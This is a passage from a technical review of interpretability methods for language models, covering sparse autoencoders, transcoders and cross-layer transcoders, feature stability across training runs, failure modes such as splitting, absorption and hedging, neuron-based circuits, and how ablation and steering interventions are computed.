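A single feature reproduces the activation with a squared error of 0.0256, about 0.1% of the activation's squared length of 26.24.

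Allowing a second feature makes this autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. With $k = 2$, the encoder also keeps the second feature, at 4.0, and the decoder returns $(3.072, 8.096)$. The second and third directions overlap, and the encoder scores each one as if it were alone, so it counts part of the activation twice. An exact code with two features exists (0.2 of the first and 5 of the third), but finding it would take a search over combinations. In practice, training gives the encoder different vectors from the decoder, which reduces the double counting. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a gap can remain between the encoder's codes and those that a separate search for each input would find.

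An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would also favour the third feature in this example. Describing $x$ exactly by the first two costs $3.2 + 4.0 = 7.2$, while the third alone costs $5.12 + 0.0256$, or about 5.15. But a smaller coefficient is cheaper still. For one feature with a direction of length 1, the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is

$$(s - c)^2 + \lambda c,$$

which is lowest at $c = s - \lambda/2$. The best coefficient is therefore 4.62, although 5.12 would give the smallest error. This effect, known as shrinkage, makes L1 autoencoders systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present. TopK keeps the full 5.12, as does JumpReLU with any threshold between 4.0 and 5.12.

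TopK has a different weakness. It uses the same number of features for every token, however simple or complicated the context. BatchTopK shares one budget of features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it reconstructs activations better than TopK, but a comparison with JumpReLU on Google's Gemma 2 2B gave mixed results for the model's predictions. They also report a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ and only 23.4% at $k = 50$. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a real language model, so this sensitivity is a reason for caution.

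### What reconstruction loss leaves out

As with the shallow loss of 2018, a small error can do more harm than a large one, because the squared error weights all directions in activation space equally and the later layers do not. In the example, suppose the next layer uses only the activation's component along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the third feature. This component is $0.8 \times 3.2 - 0.6 \times 4.0 = 0.16$ for the original activation and exactly zero for the reconstruction. If the layer multiplies it by 50, the small error changes the result from 8 to 0. A much larger error along the third feature's direction would not affect the result.

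Braun and colleagues argue that ordinary training wastes features. An autoencoder has a limited number of them, and it lowers the squared error by representing whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the network uses it. A larger dictionary may just split one feature into several narrower ones. In the extreme, it could have a separate feature for each example in the data.

They propose training the autoencoder end to end, with a loss on the network's output. The idea resembles the deep loss of 2018. The experimenter puts $\hat a$ in place of $a$, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting output probabilities $\hat y$ with the original ones, $y$:

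$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert c \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the sparsity coefficient. Like the deep loss, this one can be low even if the later layers reach the right output by a route they don't normally take. To guard against this, a second version adds the squared errors at all later layers:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = L_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a_k - a_k \rVert_2^2 ,$$

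where $L$ is the number of layers, $l$ is the layer with the autoencoder, and $\beta$ is the weight of the new term.

Braun and colleagues compared three autoencoders at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that worsened its predictions by about the same small amount, measured as the increase in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for next-token prediction, and the intact model's is 3.139.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in cross-entropy |
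|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

When they instead matched the number of active features, both end-to-end versions caused less than 45% of the damage that the ordinary autoencoder did. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computation does not seem to explain the advantage, since giving the ordinary autoencoder twice the data or a dictionary two-thirds larger did not noticeably improve it. In automated tests, the features of the version with later layers were at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones.

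As Braun and colleagues had feared, the purely end-to-end version produced activations much further from the original ones at every later layer, and it learned quite different features when they repeated the training. Adding the later layers to the loss largely removed both problems and kept most of the gain in sparsity.

Training on the output also makes cross-entropy, already a standard measure of an autoencoder's quality, less informative. Braun and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an explanation should account for the network's performance. But a good cross-entropy score after such training is still weak evidence that the network computes its output the same way without the autoencoder.

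### Transcoders: predicting what a layer computes

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in the network. To explain how features before an MLP layer produce features after it, an analyst still has to trace the effect through the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by training a sparse model to do the MLP's job. A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, with a different target. From the MLP's input $x$ it has to predict the MLP's output:

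$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, c + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder vectors $e_i$, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$. The vector $e_i$ determines which inputs activate feature $i$, and $d_i$ determines what that feature adds to the residual stream.

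This makes causes easier to trace because the stream is a sum. Feature $i$ adds $c_i d_i$ to it, and feature $j$ in a later transcoder reads it along $e_j$. On the same token, the direct contribution of $i$ to the score of $j$ is therefore

$$c_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only $c_i$ depends on the input, because the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ comes from the weights of the two transcoders. With autoencoders on either side of an MLP, the corresponding estimate is $c_i\,\partial c_j / \partial c_i$, and the derivative also depends on the input. For example, if the MLP passes on a signal only when it exceeds 1, the derivative is zero when the signal is 0.5 and positive when it is 2.

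Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose that patching on one prompt shows that this feature, which comes before the MLP, activates another feature after it. This would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do. Researchers can use the transcoder's weights to help answer both questions without running more prompts. When the encoder vector of one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small was multiplied by the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature evidently responds to certain European surnames.

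A large product $d_i \cdot e_j$ isn't enough to show that a connection matters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the strongest connections between features were hard to make sense of. They attribute this partly to connections between features that never occur together, which have no effect on real text.

The gain in traceability does not seem to make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, without knowing which method had produced each feature. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, too small a difference to favour either method.

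*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares autoencoders and transcoders on a model whose true features are known, because its MLP activates only a few of its 8,192 units at a time. The transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration, even though the autoencoder receives the MLP's output as its input and only has to find a sparse code for it. The average similarity between the true output directions and the closest ones in the autoencoder stayed between 0.365 and 0.469, where 1 would be a perfect match. The result shows that training an autoencoder to reconstruct the MLP's output does not guarantee that it will find the true features. However, the comparison probably favors transcoders, because this MLP has the same form as a TopK transcoder, unlike the MLPs of ordinary language models.

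### Cross-layer transcoders

Many features persist over several layers. If each layer has its own transcoder, the same pattern may need a new feature in every one of them. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, therefore let a feature write to more than one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

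$$c_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, c_{\ell'} .$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y_\ell$ is the prediction for the MLP's output $y_\ell$. Training covers all layers together, and the loss is

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(C\, \lVert w_{\ell,i} \rVert\, c_{\ell,i}\big),$$

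where $w_{\ell,i}$ joins all the output vectors of feature $i$ into one, and $C$ is a constant. Multiplying by the length of $w_{\ell,i}$ stops the CLT from avoiding the penalty by means of small coefficients and long vectors. The tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. With $C = 4$, a feature of strength 0.5 costs 0.96 and one of strength 5 costs 1.00. An L1 penalty would charge the stronger feature ten times as much.

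*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) replaces JumpReLU with a selection over the scores of all layers at once, so the number of active features can differ between layers.

CLTs need many weights because every feature has a separate output vector for each layer it writes to. For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, while separate transcoders would have $L$ in total. Ameisen and colleagues still found that, with equal training compute, CLTs performed better than separate transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others, because they needed fewer features in total.

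Writing to several layers also has a drawback for causal explanation. If the network builds up a pattern gradually, with each layer reinforcing the last, a CLT may represent the whole process with a single early feature. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is then simpler than the mechanism.

### Training many layers on the output

End-to-end training is harder when transcoders replace several MLP layers, because each transcoder can learn to correct the others' mistakes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested for this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained one set of transcoders on the original residual stream and another on a stream that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Both sets had the same KL loss on the final output.

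Each set worked well only under its own training conditions. Transcoders trained on the original stream raised the cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 on that stream, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when the stream contained earlier errors. Those trained with the errors raised it by as little as 0.32 under those conditions, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on the original stream. CLTs behaved the same way. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should work in both settings, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another.

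They also trained transcoders one layer at a time. These raised the cross-entropy by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single MLP, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. The group's own method, which splits the network's weights into parts instead of approximating its layers, raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all the settings. Its results varied less, but the best transcoders outperformed it under the conditions they were trained in.

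Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, use a loss that targets this kind of compensation. Their adapters explain what changed when a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received further training on step-by-step reasoning. The MLPs of the earlier model stay in place, and a transcoder at each layer learns only the difference:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{before}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{after}}(x).$$

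The loss combines a KL term on the output, the normalised squared error at every layer, an L1 penalty, and what they call a bridging loss. To compute the bridging loss, they switch between the reasoning model and its approximation partway through a run. Let $h_\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ be their activations at layer $\ell$, and let $M_{>\ell}$ and $\hat M_{>\ell}$ be their remaining layers. Then

$$L_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_\ell \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\, M_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\, \hat M_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big) \Big].$$

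The first term is small only if the original layers can continue the computation from the approximate activation, and the second only if the approximate layers can continue it from the original activation. Either term would be large if the transcoders relied on each other's errors. With 28 layers there are more than 268 million ways to mix original and approximate layers, and the bridging loss covers only two of them per layer.

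The adapters predicted the reasoning model's output well. With an average of only 0.1 active features per layer and token, their most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's in 13.6% of cases. With 10 active features, it differed in 9.2%. Using the earlier model's MLPs without adapters gave a rate of 28.5%. Fine-tuning those MLPs directly gave 8.5%, roughly the best one could expect from the same training data.

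Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without the bridging loss. The error in its activations stayed low, but its output diverged substantially more when they replaced only some of the layers. So even a loss on every layer's activations, combined with a loss on the output, did not make the layers interchangeable with the originals. It is unclear whether the bridging loss would work as well for complete transcoders, because a whole MLP is much harder to approximate than the difference between two related MLPs.

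Training on reconstruction first and using the network's output only for a final adjustment takes less compute. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this fine-tuning can improve a model's performance with transcoders in place. Direct training on the output is not always practical. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried to optimise a CLT for a score that measures how much of the network's computation its features account for, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they returned to reconstruction error as a substitute.

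### Sizes and costs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active, but its error was higher, at 21.7%. Anthropic did not publish how much compute these runs used, but it estimated how much would be needed to train CLTs for two of Google's openly available models.

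| Model | Features | Training tokens | Time on H100 processors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 3 billion | not published | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | not published | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
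| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.05 million | 300 million | 136 hours | Draye and colleagues |

The last row is an actual run with open-source software, which took 17 hours on eight processors. If every feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, a CLT of that size has about 20 billion weights, roughly 16 times as many as the model it describes. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Storage is also an obstacle. The recorded activations for the Llama run would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression and lower numerical precision reduced this to about 4.

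Anthropic's estimates are based on processors running at half their maximum speed, which other groups may not achieve. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the Llama run needed about a tenth of the computation of the smaller Gemma run, yet it took almost two-thirds of the time estimated for the Gemma run.

Separate transcoders for each layer have far fewer weights, and groups outside Anthropic have trained them on larger models. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains TopK transcoders for the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a dataset of 10 billion tokens and 32 H200 processors. The researchers excluded the beginning-of-text token because it made training unstable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trains its JumpReLU transcoders on only 400 million tokens.

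## Whether the learned features are the network's own units

An autoencoder or transcoder starts training with random weights. If its features are units that the network itself uses, training it again from different random weights should produce the same features. If it produces different ones, the variables in a causal graph built from the first run partly reflect that run's starting weights.

### Retraining from a different start

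In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired each feature in one run with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity of the paired vectors, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is lenient, since vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

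Two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. More features, or more active features per token, reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

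The overlap also depends on the selection rule. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more features across runs than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of small L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from Leask and colleagues, who found that 94% of the features in a 3,072-feature autoencoder had a close match in a second run when they compared only decoder directions.

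Some features that fail to recur are still meaningful. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the second run responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't show that a feature will recur.

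The runs may disagree partly because they divide up the same information differently. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features have weak individual effects but together occupy a subspace that recurs across runs. Two runs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, just as $(3, 1)$ had two different codes in the earlier example. A claim about the effect of the whole plane could then hold in both runs even if a claim about one axis did not. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, so the instability is less damaging than one would expect from the raw counts.

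### What identifiability theory can guarantee

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same directions and coefficients, apart from their order and sign. A nearly identifiable autoencoder can still learn features that the network doesn't use. But if two runs give incompatible accounts of the network's mechanism, at least one must be wrong.

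Stable directions alone do not make the coefficients stable. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some sets of directions, every continuous encoder has a rival that reconstructs the activations equally well with different active features on some inputs. The three directions in the previous section's example, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, show how this can happen:

$$(3.2, 4.0) = 3.2\,d_1 + 4.0\,d_2 = 0.2\,d_1 + 5\,d_3 .$$

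Both codes are exact and have two active features. Ablating the first feature leaves $(0, 4)$ under the first code and $(3, 4)$ under the second. The measured effect of ablating a feature can therefore differ between codes even when its direction is identical in both.

A condition from the theory of compressed sensing rules this out. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions. The condition requires that

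$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for some $\delta < 1$ and all sufficiently sparse $z$. Suppose two codes $c$ and $c'$ give the same reconstruction, so that $D(c - c') = 0$. If the condition holds for $z = c - c'$, the left-hand inequality forces $c = c'$. In the example, $c - c' = (3, 4, -5)$, which $D$ turns into zero, so the condition fails.

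A large autoencoder has too many combinations of features to check them all, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations from the active features of two observed inputs. They prove that two autoencoders meeting this weaker condition approximately agree on directions and coefficients, and that the disagreement vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

The proof needs two further assumptions. Within each set of active features, the coefficients must vary freely over some range, so they cannot always keep fixed ratios. The features must also occur in varied combinations, including, for every feature, some pairs of inputs that share only that feature. The second assumption excludes simple hierarchies. If a "poodle" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, any two inputs that share "poodle" also share "dog", so the theorem does not cover a code that represents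 both properties separately.

Nelson and colleagues also tested three changes to the standard TopK design. They allowed negative coefficients, penalized violations of the condition, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They measured agreement as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. On synthetic data with 4,096 independent random directions, the three changes together raised agreement from 0.113 to 0.997.

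The result did not carry over to Pythia 160M. The full design had the lowest reconstruction error there, but its agreement was 0.375, slightly below the 0.398 of standard TopK. Allowing negative coefficients without the other two changes gave the highest agreement, 0.631. Adding the penalty lowered this to 0.526, although the penalty helped on an image model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in optimisation. The squared error on Pythia was between 0.148 and 0.179 for activations of length 1, far from the limit in which the theorem guarantees agreement.

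### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Better agreement would not remove errors that the training loss itself encourages. Three of these can each produce a convincing but false causal story.

Splitting divides one property of the network among several features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two clusters of points, so there were only two features to find. For a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary. Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to work out who receives something. At least ten features shared a yes-or-no property of a name's position, and most of them were active on separate small groups of prompts.

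An experimenter who ablates one of those ten features would see an effect on only a few prompts and might conclude that position hardly matters. Graphs made for individual prompts could likewise show different causes when the network uses the same one every time. Ablating all ten features together would expose the mistake, but only if the experimenter knew to group them. Splitting can also reveal real distinctions. Shi and colleagues found no study establishing whether these ten features have separate causal roles.

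Absorption leaves a general feature inactive on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific feature reconstructs its part of the activation. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along $w_1$ and "is the word *short*" along a perpendicular direction $w_2$, both of length 1. Its activation on "short" is then $w_1 + w_2$. An autoencoder with one feature for each property needs two coefficients of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. If the "short" feature instead has the direction vector $w_1 + w_2$, the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on this word. The reconstruction is equally exact, and the penalty falls to 1, or to 1.41 if all direction vectors must have length 1.

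Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was inactive on "short" but otherwise tracked words beginning with S. When they ablated a feature specific to "short", the score of the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average of the incorrect letters. Ablating any other feature changed this difference by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared once they removed the first-letter component from the "short" feature's direction.

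For this word, the "short" feature carries the first-letter information, and the general first-letter feature is inactive. A causal graph would show the "short" feature leading to the letter S and no first-letter feature, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network has memorised the spelling of "short". Ablating the general feature would seem to confirm this, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. Across a broader set of autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity, but those tests covered only first-letter spelling and used hand-set thresholds.

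In hedging, the opposite of splitting, an autoencoder with too few features merges properties that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues define hedging but give no measured case, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose a network represents "about cooking" as $(1, 0)$ and "contains measurements" as $(0, 1)$. Both properties are present in 40% of texts, each occurs alone in 10%, and 40% have neither. An autoencoder with one feature and no constant vector has an average squared error of 0.5 if the feature points along "about cooking", but only 0.1 if it points halfway between the two properties.

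A text about cooking that contains no measurements has activation $(1, 0)$. Ablating the merged feature subtracts $(0.5, 0.5)$, which leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$. An output that depends only on measurements may therefore change, even though the text contains none. An analyst who had named the feature "cooking" would then wrongly conclude that the network uses the topic to produce this output.

A wider autoencoder reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Allowing too few active features per token can also mix correlated properties, and Shi and colleagues report that many commonly used autoencoders may have this problem. But the network may itself store correlated properties together, so a feature that mixes them is not always an error. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about how the network uses those properties.

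### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a readable feature is evidence that the network has learned something. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

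In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that repeated tokens no longer shared the same input. The descriptions then scored near chance. This suggests that a random network can preserve enough of the structure of language for an autoencoder to find readable features, even though the network has not learned to use them.

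The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. In random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few, regardless of layer. In trained networks, their activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average description score cannot establish that the features take part in learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

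Heap and colleagues cite two studies that limit the result further. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that board games may differ from language, because useful concepts in chess need not be rare the way concepts in language are. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer language model from a random one by their description scores. The Pythia results partly fit this finding, since scores for random networks were relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew.

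*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a random baseline to the autoencoder instead of the network. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions stayed fixed at random values scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders with frozen random directions were markedly worse at changing a model's answer in a particular way through a few edits to their features. Intervention tests can therefore reveal a difference that is barely visible in description scores, but only for the chosen task.

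### The case for plain neurons

These difficulties have revived interest in neurons, which are the same whoever analyses the network and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many respond to several unrelated things, and because circuits seemed to need far too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the second reason in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

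One study searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". Each circuit had to account for the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, whose entries each mix many neurons. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits built from autoencoder features.

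A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. It replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it computes gradients, and needs one backward pass through the model instead of the older method's ten. Arora and colleagues then tested the selected neurons in the original model. Fixing all but about 200 neurons at their average values preserved almost all of the preference for the correct verb, while fixing only those 200 removed almost all of it. They count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

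In a harder task, the model was given a city and had to name the capital of its state. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as identifying the state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. This shows that neurons can form a compact causal graph for some behaviours.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector and its direction each have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, these features accounted for about half of all feature activity in later layers. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, their share of activity rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. They made up only 5.9%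 to 37.1% of the features, but accounted for a larger share of the activity because each was active far more often than an ordinary feature.

To see which features recur, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. The last two columns follow from the counts they published:

| Features per transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Share of neuron features that recur | Share of other features that recur |
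|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 91% | 1% |

The contrast is large, but the paper's claim that only neuron features recur is too strong. In the transcoders with a million features, slightly more than half of the recurring features did not match a neuron. Neuron features also made up only 13% to 25% of the activity in these runs, well below their share in the late layers of the published Gemma transcoders. How much of a transcoder consists of copied neurons evidently depends on how it was trained.

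A separate test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in each entry of a layer's input changes each entry of its output. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3 with all the transcoder's features, about 0.3 with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features. So the other features help reproduce the MLP's output but hardly help predict how it responds to small changes in the input. Even 0.3 is low, so estimates of first-order effects from a transcoder may be inaccurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether larger interventions give the same ranking.

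An ablation experiment gave direct evidence that some neuron features matter. Previous work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Ablating the contributions of the matching neuron features reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Training may exaggerate the difference between the two groups. In the TopK transcoders, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions, so one would expect them to differ between seeds. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features had moved a good deal. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoder vectors at neuron directions, 92% of its features ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. A match with a neuron can therefore result from initialisation, and doesn't by itself prove that training has discovered the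 network's own unit.

### What transcoders add

The same experiments also give reasons to keep transcoders, which reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately than a small set of its most active neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only those neurons in place of the full MLP, the model's predictions became much worse. After they trained a linear correction for the neurons' output, the predictions came closer to the original model's than with transcoders, but the reconstruction of the MLP's output was still less accurate. The neuron-based replacement that performed best therefore required some training.

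Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features outside their strongest activations. On an automated sorting test, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the whole range. On one prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons that each responded to several things. The transcoder combined a few neurons into features that responded specifically to red.

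Transcoder features had the largest advantage over neurons on two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 of these phrases and looked for the single unit that best detected each. Neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on the usual accuracy measure. But the text on which the selected unit was most active contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can therefore help separate texts that contain a phrase from texts that don't, while responding mainly to something else.

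An analyst who wants to follow a specific phrase through a network would therefore find a suitable variable much more often in a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network itself represents such phrases as units. A transcoder can lower its reconstruction error by giving a common phrase its own feature, even if the MLP produces the same output through many neurons that aren't specific to the phrase.

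## Changing a feature and measuring the effect

Intervening on a feature can test whether a network uses it, but the result depends on the new coefficient and on how the experimenter handles the reconstruction error.

### Four ways to edit an activation

The common interventions all add some multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. With $a$ for the activation, $c_i$ for the coefficient of feature $i$ and $d_i$ for its direction, they are:

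| Intervention | Edited activation | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $a - c_i d_i$ | zero |
| Mean ablation | $a + (m_i - c_i)\, d_i$ | $m_i$, the feature's average over a reference set |
| Patching | $a + (c_i' - c_i)\, d_i$ | $c_i'$, the value recorded on another input |
| Steering | $a + \varepsilon d_i$ | the old one plus a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ |

Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation also changes inputs where the feature is inactive. If a feature has a coefficient of 5 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest, its average is 0.05, so mean ablation raises the coefficient from zero to 0.05 on the other 99 tokens. Steering adds a fixed amount of the feature to every token, whether or not the feature was active.

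These formulas leave the reconstruction error in place. Take the activation $(3.2, 4.0)$ from the earlier example, where the autoencoder keeps one feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and coefficient 5.12. Zero ablation gives

$$(3.2, 4.0) - 5.12 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.128, -0.096),$$

which is exactly the reconstruction error. An experimenter could instead set the coefficient to zero in the code and pass on only what the decoder returns. No other feature is active and the constant is zero, so the network would then receive $(0, 0)$.

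The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose again that the next layer multiplies the activation's component along $(0.8, -0.6)$ by 50. This direction is perpendicular to the feature's, so the feature has no influence on the result, which is 8. After the ablation that keeps the error, the result is still 8. After the ablation that drops the error, it is 0, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the whole change to the feature. Comparing the ablated run with a run on the unedited reconstruction, which also gives 0, would avoid this mistake, but the baseline would then be a network that already behaves abnormally.

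### What a label leaves out

An autoencoder's features have no names when training ends. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) argues that such a description covers only when a feature is active, not what it adds to the network. For example, the "short" feature in the previous section would get its label from that word, and the label would omit that the feature also supplies the word's first letter.

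Liu and Deng use the weights to find which tokens activate a feature and which tokens it directly promotes. They find the activating tokens by multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. They find the promoted tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. They call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens resemble one another and its scores are concentrated on few tokens.

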